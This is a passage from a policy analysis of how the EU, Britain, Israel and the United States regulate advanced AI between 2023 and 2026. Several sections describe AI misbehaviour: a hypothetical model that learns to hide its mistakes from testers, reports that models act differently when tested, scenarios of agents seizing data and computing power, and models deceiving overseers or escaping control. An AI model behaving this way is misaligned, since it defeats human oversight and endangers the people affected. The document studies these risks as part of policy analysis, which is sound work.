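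Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or tampering. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the model that hides its mistakes were above the threshold, the AI Office could act on the company that trained it. Below the threshold, the developer would mainly have to give information to the firms that use the model, which would help less if the developer had not noticed the fault.

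Recital 110 of the Act says that systemic risks may include help with biological or nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital guides the reading of a law but creates no duty. This one helps to interpret a binding article on systemic risk, so loss of control reaches the highest of the five levels indirectly. The Act comes closer than any government document discussed so far to making a company legally responsible for checking alignment. The company must assess and reduce the risk with the methods available, which may not be adequate.

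Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations would take about a ninth as many two years later, so an equally capable model could fall well below the threshold. Half of the respondents to the British consultation considered computing power inadequate for this purpose, and the British government proposed to combine it with tests of capability. But a company can estimate computing power before training begins, when there is no model to test. The Commission may change the threshold as the technology develops.

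The Act also largely excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. The Commission's 2020 white paper left the same gap for a very capable model in its developer's laboratory. Some of the dangers in the recital, such as a model that trains other models, could arise in the laboratory first.

The Act also does not give injured people a right to compensation. They can complain to an authority and, for some high-risk decisions, ask for an explanation. The sepsis patient's family would instead benefit from the EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, which explicitly covers software. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm if the claimant shows that this is likely, so the family would no longer have to reconstruct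 exactly what went wrong inside the model.

### Israel's sector-led policy

Israel chose an approach close to the British one. In a December 2023 policy on AI regulation and ethics, its Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology and its Ministry of Justice advised against a general AI law for the time being. Under the policy, existing regulators would oversee AI in their own fields in proportion to the risk, preferring flexible tools such as standards, guidance and self-regulation. The policy also set out common ethical principles based on the OECD's and proposed a central body of experts to advise regulators and coordinate their work.

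The two ministries listed seven challenges: discrimination, human oversight, explainability, telling people when they are dealing with AI, safety, accountability and liability, and privacy. The main subjects included liability and fairness, as in Britain, but none of the seven is specific to very capable AI. Israel would divide responsibility for the same three products in much the same way, with its health, banking and education authorities each supervising the organisation in its field.

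Israel particularly emphasized compatibility with foreign rules, which suits a small country whose technology firms sell mostly abroad. An Israeli company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to follow the AI Act whatever Israel decides. Israel also has less power than the EU to make a large American developer change its model, because the developer could more easily do without Israeli customers. Sector-led regulation may therefore have fewer disadvantages for Israel than for Britain, which wanted to lead the world in AI safety and had companies such as Google DeepMind developing frontier models in London.

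## 2023 to 2024: catastrophic risk and alignment research in government policy

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government made a central team responsible for monitoring the risk of AGI and left most other AI risks to existing regulators. Seven months later it hosted the first major international summit on AI safety and opened an institute to test the most capable models. Viscount Camrose, a technology minister, acknowledged to a parliamentary committee that the government's emphasis had shifted towards safety. He said the white paper's tone had perhaps favoured innovation at the expense of safety, though its content had not.

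Surprise at ChatGPT and public warnings about AI both contributed to the shift. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite that startled the West in 1957. In March 2023 thousands of people, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined leading researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some of these signatories were selling the technology, so they knew it well but also had a financial interest in it.

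The British government had already announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million. The Taskforce built a research team inside government and obtained promises of early access to leading companies' models. It was also meant to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen the country's AI capabilities, so some of the £100 million may not have been for safety.

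### Why the British paper did not centre on AGI

The UK Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, part of a government discussion paper on frontier AI. The annex includes a note that it is not a statement of government policy, so it counts as advice.

The experts' estimates of when AGI might arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. They also defined it differently, so they would probably disagree about whether a system qualified even after somebody had built it. Many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in the systems that were supposed to lead to it. But the Office mainly argued that a model's risks come from what it can do and how people use it, whether or not it matches people across a wide range of tasks. A model that was far better than any person at finding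 software flaws but could not plan a holiday would be dangerous even though it was not AGI.

This is a better reason for setting AGI aside than Germany gave in 2018, when its government excluded "strong" AI from its strategy by definition. Officials who watch for particular abilities can notice them regardless of what research produced them. The Office named several abilities that future systems would need, including better memory and planning, more autonomy and some capacity to improve themselves after release. Most definitions of AGI would require the same abilities, so measuring them is also a way to watch for AGI.

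The range of a system's abilities does matter for testing, as the Office itself pointed out, because the more general a system is, the harder it is to test against all its possible applications before release. A regulator can try out triage software on old patient records, but nobody can check in advance everything that a system capable of almost any office job might do.

The UK government's annex includes five scenarios for 2030, which the Office developed with more than 30 experts from industry and academia and officials from across government.

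| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers combine systems into highly capable autonomous agents | Attacks and accidents; agents seize data and computing power to finish their tasks |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Large companies automate work with narrow, tightly controlled systems | Unemployment, poverty and undetected bias |
| AI "Wild West" | Many suppliers offer moderately capable systems | Fraud and cloned voices on a scale that overwhelms the authorities |
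| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A large company launches a system that appears to be AGI | Testers cannot tell whether it is hiding something from them |
| AI disappoints | Systems have improved only a little | Errors, some misuse and stagnating productivity |

The scenarios were not predictions, and the Office left new government action out of them so that officials could test different policies against each one. It included no largely favourable outcome because most of the experts thought that some intervention would be necessary. In February 2024, ministers proposed rules for the few companies with the most powerful models. Such rules would suit the fourth scenario, in which one company controls the system, but would do much less in the first, where many open-source developers, some of them abroad, build the dangerous agents.

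The Office found insufficient evidence to rule out existential risk from misaligned or inadequately controlled future systems, and reported that many experts considered it very unlikely. Being unable to rule out the risk is a weak conclusion, since evidence can rarely rule out a disaster involving technology that does not exist yet. The Office's account of what would have to happen first is more useful. A model would have to gain control of something important, such as weapons or financial systems, and prevent people from correcting it or switching it off. Officials can look for signs of those abilities without agreeing on how likely the disaster is.

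The Office also listed possible defences, including measures to keep systems aligned with human values and intent, limits on the tools a model can use, and tripwires that shut a model down if it misbehaves. The Office judged these methods "not well developed" and reported that experts disagreed about whether reliable shutdown was feasible. These findings make a good case for funding alignment research, but the paper summarised evidence and did not propose any spending.

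### What 28 countries signed at Bletchley

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at Bletchley Park. They wrote that substantial risks might arise from intentional misuse of AI or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They attributed these risks partly to not understanding what AI models can do, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

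The signatories included the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Nigeria, Israel and Singapore, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. This was a considerable change for some of them. Germany had limited its 2018 strategy to AI for specific problems, and China's 2021 ethical norms had required human control of AI without discussing why a system might escape it.

The declaration committed its signatories to little. They promised to study the risks together, to build policies that could differ with national circumstances, and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They did not set a budget or assign any of this work to a named body, so the declaration is only a stated position. It names alignment as a source of risk but does not single out alignment research, and it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It also lists fairness, accountability,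 bias and privacy among the matters that governments need to address, but not liability.

The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, but its phrase about control and alignment reappears in recital 110 of the EU AI Act, where it helps courts and officials interpret the law.

China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the summit, and Singapore published its second national AI strategy a month after it. Both governments accepted the same sentence about alignment in the declaration as the United States and Britain, so the declaration is useful for comparing them with other governments.

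### A duty to report in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the summit. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to CounselStack's online copy of part of the US Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). The order (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023) covered subjects from immigration to housing, but its main provision on catastrophic risk concerned "dual-use foundation models".

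These were models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the values a developer adjusts in training) that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's three examples were helping people without expertise to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses, which was sensible because users often find ways around safeguards.

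Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report on such models. They had to tell the government about:

- their plans for training a model and how they protected the process;
- who held the trained model's weights (its parameters) and how they guarded them against theft;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done in response.

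Until the government had written its own guidance on testing, the reports had to include the results of any tests the company had run for certain dangers, including the possibility that a model could copy itself. This left a gap because companies did not have to run the tests, and one that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had no result to report.

The Commerce Department was to decide which models the duty covered. In the meantime, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The general threshold was ten times the one the EU later adopted.

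Loss of control reached the highest of the five levels of treatment in this executive order because companies had a related legal duty. Alignment research was absent. Biden told the National Science Foundation to fund a research network on privacy technology within 120 days and to establish at least four more AI research institutes within 540 days, but he gave no agency a comparable instruction on alignment. The government would therefore have learned that a model could deceive its overseers, but would not have paid for any work on how to prevent this.

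For AI already in use, Biden's order continued the sector-led approach of earlier administrations. It told the housing department to explain how discrimination law applies to software that screens tenants, and the labor department to do the same for AI hiring tools used by federal contractors. Biden could only encourage independent regulators to act, for example by clarifying how far a firm must check the AI services it buys. The order also required the health department to set up a programme to record clinical errors caused by AI. It could have helped other hospitals learn from the sepsis patient's death, but the order gave her family no new claim to compensation.

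### Institutes that test models

The Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit. The UK government asked it to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic research on safety, and share information with other governments, companies and the public. Its early tests were to cover misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. To assess loss of control, testers would look at whether a system could deceive its operators, copy itself without help, or adapt when people tried to intervene. They might also track how far people could use AI to build more powerful AI.

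The institute had no authority to stop a company from releasing a model and would not certify any model as safe. It relied on companies to give it access to their models. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that governments and companies had agreed at the summit to work together on testing, but the agreement was not legally binding.

Testing for loss of control was funded, so it reaches the highest level. The government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute still needed it. The position of alignment research is less clear. The founding document does not use the word "alignment", but it commits the institute to "foundational AI safety research" in areas that others have neglected, such as the effects of training models on AI-generated data, ways to reduce the filter bubbles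 that personalised assistants create, and methods for responsible open-source development. Researchers at the institute could work on alignment, but their remit did not require it.

Testing cannot replace alignment research. A good evaluation might reveal that the model in the earlier example had learned to hide its mistakes from human testers, but the developer would still need a way to train a model that does not hide them. Penalising the mistakes that testers find may only teach the model to hide them better. The government recognised part of this problem when it wrote that evaluations may have fundamental limits and that evaluators sometimes underestimate what a system can do.

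At the summit, the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). The institute was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. A year later, the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave it more specific tasks. Within 180 days, it was to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously or automate the development of other dangerous models. The institute also had to write guidance for developers and report to the president at least once a year.

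These tests were also voluntary, and the deadline was April 2025, three months after the next president took office. Biden's main concern in the memorandum was that the United States might lose its lead to competitors. He presented testing as a way to protect that lead, arguing that the country had historically led in setting the standards that make new technologies reliable. A government that values safety for this reason may well fund it generously, but it has less reason to share its findings with a rival.

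The Biden administration came closer to alignment research here than in the 2023 order. It told eight departments and agencies to prioritise research on AI safety and trustworthiness, and suggested interpretability and formal methods among the possible topics. Interpretability could help researchers find out what goal a model has learned. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets its specification, so they are useful only if people can first write down what they want the model to do. The passage does not use the word "alignment" or attach a sum to the research, so the research counts as an assigned task.

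### A shared account of the evidence

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to have scientists write a report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the work and provided a secretariat at its institute. An interim edition appeared in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 100 experts contributed, with advice from a panel representing 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Governments and companies had no influence over the content, although companies could comment on drafts.

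The report covered what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist to reduce them. It did not recommend policies. This made it easier for governments to support, because two countries can accept the same evidence about cyberattacks while disagreeing about whether to license developers. But a government could also support the report and do nothing about the risks it describes.

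A UK minister cited the report's first edition to argue that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The argument was part of a statement to Parliament about the British institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. An international source for the first kind of risk was useful because security bodies are more familiar with misuse.

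Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the report's second edition, published in February 2026, as the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. Its backers included Britain, China and the EU, but not the United States. The US Commerce Department had backed the first edition, and American officials commented on drafts of the second before declining to support the final text. It was unclear whether they objected to the content or were withdrawing from international agreements more generally.

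The decision had little practical effect on the report, which was not binding and did not need American approval. The loss was mainly diplomatic. In 2025 a British or Chinese official could remind an American counterpart that both their governments had supported the same account of the risks. They could not do this with the new edition, although most of the companies whose models it discusses are American. The timing was also unfortunate because the evidence had become stronger. The second edition reported that models increasingly behave differently when people are testing them, which is a serious problem for institutes whose main work is testing.

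### The objection that present harms lose out

Some critics think governments have paid too much attention to these risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this objection for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present and future harms could, in theory, be complementary. They object to longtermism, which they define as the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions, and to the calculations its supporters use.

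To illustrate their worry, suppose ten trillion people could live in the future and a policy would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. The expected gain is 10,000 lives, so the policy would rank above a hospital that is certain to save 5,000. Yet nobody can measure a change of one in a billion, and a different guess about the future population could reverse the ranking.

Loi and colleagues argue that such figures look more scientific than they are, because the probabilities come from expert opinion rather than repeated observation. They add that the calculation leaves out human dignity and basic rights because these are hard to multiply. Slower routes to disaster may also receive too little weight. For example, human rights violations might erode democracy until countries could no longer cooperate against any serious threat. They also argue that a focus on superintelligence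 suits AI companies, which can appear responsible by funding safety research while avoiding accountability for the harm they cause now.

Much of this is persuasive as criticism of longtermist philosophy, but the government documents of 2023 and 2024 do not rely on that philosophy. The signatories at Bletchley were worried that models that already existed, or might soon, could cause catastrophic harm, including to people alive today. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of ten million deaths would justify serious precautions, without counting trillions of hypothetical future people. The objection about false precision still applies, because that probability would be a guess.

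The claim about companies is also weaker for governments than for philanthropists. A company may be happy to fund research on distant dangers, but government rules on such dangers impose costs on it long before any catastrophe happens. Order 14110, while it was in force, made developers disclose information about their models, and the EU AI Act allows the Commission to fine a developer that fails to manage systemic risks.

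The Government Office for Science had offered a partial reply in the UK government's 2023 annex. It expected future risks to include more acute versions of present ones, so that learning what works against today's harms would help prepare for some of the later ones. It also agreed with the critics that concentrating on unpredictable risks at the expense of clear ones would be inefficient. Present and future risks overlap when a model conceals its mistakes, since the same fault could harm a patient today and defeat human oversight of a more capable system later. They overlap much less when a bank chooses between equal approval rates and equal error rates, because that choice does not affect whether people could shut down an AI system.

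The evidence is mixed on whether attention to catastrophic risk displaced other work. Loi and colleagues point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, directed to safety research focused on alignment. This was private money, and it might not otherwise have gone to the causes they favour. In Order 14110, loss of control takes up a few lines, while workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy each have a section. The British institute included bias and discrimination in its tests.

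The critics have a stronger case on British spending. The Frontier AI Taskforce's initial £100 million was ten times what the government announced in February 2024 to help all its regulators prepare for AI, even though those regulators would have to deal with faulty diagnoses and unfair loans. But a shortage of money does not explain why the government also postponed decisions on liability, because a law that made it easier for the sepsis patient's family to prove their case would have cost the Treasury very little.

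## 2025 and 2026: the United States

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, ending its requirement that developers report on their most capable models. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked it along with 77 other orders and memoranda, for reasons that concern diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation but not AI. Trump also had his national security adviser review every national security memorandum of the Biden years, including the 2024 memorandum that called for tests of frontier models before release.

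Three days later, Trump argued in Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) that the earlier policies were barriers to innovation, and he made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that aim. They also had 180 days to write an action plan.

### Interpretability and control in the Action Plan

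The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan describes a race in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. Most of its recommendations are about winning that race through data centres, electricity, chips, skills, exports and faster adoption of AI by government and industry.

The Action Plan does not mention AGI, superintelligence, existential risk or catastrophic risk, even in its footnotes. It uses the word "alignment", but never to mean that a system pursues what its developers or users intend. For example, the White House wanted to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points" and hoped for more alignment among allies on export controls. The new federal research plan that the Action Plan calls for could still reintroduce AI alignment.

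Even so, one part of the Action Plan covers some of the same ground under other names. The White House wrote that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that its behaviour is therefore hard to predict. It recommended that DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness. It also recommended giving these three subjects priority in the next federal research plan and having several departments organise a hackathon in which academics would look for faults in AI systems.

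Interpretability might reveal that the model in the earlier example had learned to hide its mistakes. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail. The plan does not define "AI control systems". Safety researchers use "AI control" for methods that limit the damage a model can do even if it has learned the wrong goal, such as having a second model check its work or denying it internet access. These methods are valuable because they can be used before alignment is solved. But an engineer could take the plan's term to mean the software that keeps a drone on course.

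The stated purpose of the research is to make advanced AI usable in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave the same reason in 2021. A military customer mainly needs to know that a system will perform its mission. A programme for that customer may not test whether a model would behave differently if it could detect that nobody was checking, although the tools for testing the two overlap a good deal. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) considered this research central to the plan and welcomed it. The heading begins with "Invest", but the plan gives no sum, so the research counts as an assigned task on the five levels of treatment.

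### Testing models, and a stricter rule for biology

The plan gave much of the work on testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's new name for its AI Safety Institute since the month before. CAISI and its parent agency were to publish guidelines that other federal agencies could use to evaluate AI for their own purposes and for compliance with existing law. The plan also said that regulators should, "over time", explore using evaluations when they apply that law to AI. This approach is still sector-led regulation, but it gives regulators better ways to test AI, which might have helped a medical regulator notice that triage software was missing cases of sepsis.

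The Action Plan also calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It names cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and new security vulnerabilities. Biden's 2024 memorandum had also called for tests of whether a model could do harm autonomously. The Action Plan mentions "backdoors and other malicious behavior" only in adversaries' AI. An American model that had learned a dangerous goal by accident could be covered only by the introduction's general promise to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks".

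The White House was much stricter about biology. It wanted every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". A single careless supplier could send a dangerous sequence to the wrong person, so promises from most suppliers would not be enough. The same argument could apply to frontier model developers, but the plan does not extend it to them.

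The plan also encourages open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and lets developers decide whether to release them. Start-ups can build on such models cheaply, and academics need access to the weights for much of their interpretability research. But a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The plan does not require testing before release, which is more important for these models than for any others.

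### Fairness as freedom from ideology

The Action Plan treats bias as a political problem and does not discuss AI that discriminates against groups of people. It directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use. It also directs federal agencies to buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

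In December 2025 Trump made a similar complaint about state law in Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). According to the order, a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", for example, may force AI models "to produce false results" to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently.

This objection has some force for the bank that can predict perfectly who will repay. If a law required the bank to approve equal numbers from groups A and B, it would have to lend to people it knew would default. The predictions could remain true, since only the bank's use of them would change. But the objection fails for a system that makes more errors about one group than another. Facial analysis that often misjudges darker-skinned women gives true results more often once its developer fixes those errors.

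Colorado's law requires developers to take care to protect consumers from discrimination, as Kraus (2026) explains in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*. Businesses that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, must manage the risk and assess its impact every year. The law does not simply demand equal approval rates. It had not taken effect when Kraus wrote in April 2026, and he thought the state might well amend it first.

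### State law and liability

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so in Order 14365 Trump used less direct methods:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of the remaining money in a federal broadband programme.
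- Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or not enforcing them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national standard for what developers must report and disclose about their models, which would override conflicting state rules.
- Two presidential advisers were to draft a recommendation for Congress.

A national disclosure standard could restore part of what developers had to report under Order 14110, but the commission only had to decide whether to adopt one. The December order does not mention liability.

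The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, recommends that Congress replace state laws that impose undue burdens with a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and could decide where data centres go and how their own agencies use AI. But they could not regulate the development of AI, unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it, or "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

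The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to rely instead on industry-led standards and existing regulators with subject-matter expertise. Kraus points out that these regulators focus on applications, so the recommendation would shield development from federal as well as state rules. The British government had conceded in 2024 that its sector regulators might leave developers of highly capable models unaccountable. Two years later, the White House recommended a similar arrangement and wanted to stop the states from regulating AI development themselves.

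The effect on liability would depend on how the harm happened. Protecting the developer is reasonable if a hospital unlawfully uses adult triage software on infants. If the software misses a case of sepsis while a hospital is using it properly, no third party has broken the law, so the patient's family could probably still bring an ordinary product liability claim. The hardest case is a terrorist who makes a biological weapon with help from a model whose developer never tested it for that danger. The terrorist's conduct is unlawful, so a state could not penalise the developer, even though the developer was the party best placed to prevent the harm.

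It is unclear whether "penalize" covers compensation as well as fines. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2026) took the broader view that the framework would shield developers from lawsuits. The White House did not propose a general federal compensation rule to replace the state rules it wanted to remove, and warned Congress against "open-ended liability" in laws that protect children.

None of this is binding unless Congress acts. Republican leaders supported the framework, but Bloomberg Government wrote that a lack of consensus could doom it. A draft bill by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn differed from the framework in that it would place a duty of care on chatbot developers and give state child safety laws stronger protection.

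### Early access under Executive Order 14409

Trump dealt with the most capable models more directly in June 2026. Most of Executive Order 14409 is about defending computer systems, including those of rural hospitals and community banks, but one part creates a procedure for what it calls "covered frontier models". The text in the Federal Register gave agencies 60 days to prepare it. It works as follows:

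1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and set a threshold above which a model is covered.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
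4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days end when the company releases the model to partners, which may be well before the public release. If a company planned to give its model to a group of banks on 1 October, officials could start work on it in early September, and the public might not get the model until November.

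A threshold based on what a model can do is less likely than Order 14110's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to become obsolete as training methods grow more efficient, but this one measures only hacking ability. A model that could help make a biological weapon or deceive its overseers would be covered only if it was also good at hacking. These abilities may often occur together, since general-purpose models tend to improve at many things at once, but the order does not tell officials to test for the other abilities under this procedure. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for attackers to learn from them, but it also prevents outside researchers from judging whether the threshold is in the right place.

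Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The NSA can decide that a model is covered, but if the company does not submit it, officials have little to test before its release. Under a further clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so an agency could not cite the procedure as a legal basis for making developers wait for its approval. Congress could still pass a licensing law, because the clause only governs how to read that part of the order.

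The order also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This assumes that a person directed the attack, so it is of little use when agents do something nobody asked them to do, as happened at OpenAI the following month.

### A new name and a one-page Accord

The September order that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents is Executive Order 14434, according to *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026). The White House applied the change to official communications, websites, reports and policy documents, but did not change existing laws.

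The unchanged legal definition of AI refers to "human-defined objectives", which overlooks much of the alignment problem because a trained model may pursue an objective that nobody defined. The OECD had changed similar wording in 2023 to cover implicit objectives. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new statutory definition. If Congress applied the new name to the old definition, US officials would have no ordinary word for AI far more capable than people.

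On the day he signed the order, Trump published a one-page agreement, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also counts six and describes the agreement as voluntary.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, explained the companies' pledge at the White House, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Each company would have internal controls to detect problems and carry out its own risk reviews. Outside auditors and evaluators would then examine its work, and its board would independently review their reports. Zuckerberg said the aim was to give people confidence that "the technology works in the way that we intend".

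This is close to a definition of alignment, although it also describes ordinary product safety, such as making sure a car's brakes work. How well the four layers would work depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and do. Suppose the model that hides its mistakes passes the company's own review because its answers look right. An auditor who reads only the paperwork would see only that the review took place. An auditor with access to the model might discover the fault, but would need tests that the model does not distinguish from ordinary use. The board could then delay the release, at a cost to the shareholders it represents.

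Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force. That would change policy considerably, since a legal duty to accept outside audits would go beyond the reporting Biden had required.

### How much concerns superintelligence in the older sense

The table applies the five levels of treatment to the four main policy documents from before the change of name.

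| Document | AGI or superintelligence | Alignment or control research | Misuse for cyberattacks or weapons | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Absent | Task assigned | Task assigned | Task assigned: review federal cases that burden innovation |
| Order 14365, December 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Recommendations to Congress, March 2026 | Absent | Absent | Position stated, as "national security considerations" | Position stated: limit developers' exposure |
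| Order 14409, June 2026 | Absent | Absent | Task assigned | Absent |

The first column would look much the same for many national strategies, but the United States had taken positions on general AI in 2016 and 2023, and most of the companies closest to building it are American. Soon after the Action Plan appeared, a commentary in Insurance Journal (2025) argued that AGI and superintelligence would make it even harder to see how a system reaches its results, and that the plan did not address this problem.

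The absence of particular tasks matters more than the absence of the words. If DARPA's programme finds a way to read a model's goals, that will help with superintelligence whatever the government calls it. But none of the four documents directs anyone to watch for signs of general AI, as the Obama administration did, or to test whether an American model could escape human control. The Accord might lead to such tests if the auditors chose to run them.

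### The case for cooperation

*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the White House meeting in September, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Since 2025, the administration has defended this preference by arguing that the United States is in a race with its adversaries and that burdensome rules would slow it down. Vance also told the Paris summit in February 2025 that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit established companies, and Trump argued in the December order that start-ups would struggle to comply with 50 different sets of state rules.

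Cooperation also has practical advantages. Frontier developers have the models and employ many of the people who understand them, so officials may learn more in 30 days with the developers' cooperation than by demanding documents. The six companies also signed a common agreement while Congress was still divided over a law.

The argument about start-ups is weaker for the laws most relevant to catastrophic risk. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, applies to large AI companies and requires them to publish and follow a plan for managing frontier risks. Kraus thinks this duty is a likely target of the proposed ban on state regulation of development. A single national law with the same duty could remove the patchwork of state laws just as well. The argument about the race supports some safety measures, such as protecting models from theft, but it also gives companies a reason to rush tests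 that might delay a release. Trump himself has discussed joint guardrails with China's president.

A more basic weakness of voluntary agreements is that the company with the most to fear from an audit has the most reason to avoid one. The Accord does not bind developers that did not sign it, or people who modify open-weight models. A company may also sign while in a dispute with the government. Four days before Anthropic signed, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A company in that position may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from the White House, which could make such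 agreements more effective but makes them less predictable than law.

Mazarr and Agachi (2025) make a different criticism in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They describe the Action Plan as a wide-ranging outline of short- and medium-term steps to preserve American advantages in AI. But they argue that the country has paid little attention to a comprehensive national strategy, and that plans for the technology do not fully consider how it could transform the economy, the military and government. The study is meant to help with a strategy that extends to AGI and superintelligence, and it sets out six model strategies and some steps worth taking under any of them.

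The White House might reply that its plan was never meant to do this, since the introduction promises "clear policy goals for near-term execution". That is a fair defence, because a government can begin building power stations without a theory of superintelligence. But some near-term decisions, including the release of open-weight models, are hard to reverse. ARI raised a narrower political concern, warning that withholding money from states and requiring "objective" models could divide the parties on a subject where they had largely agreed.

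### California goes to court

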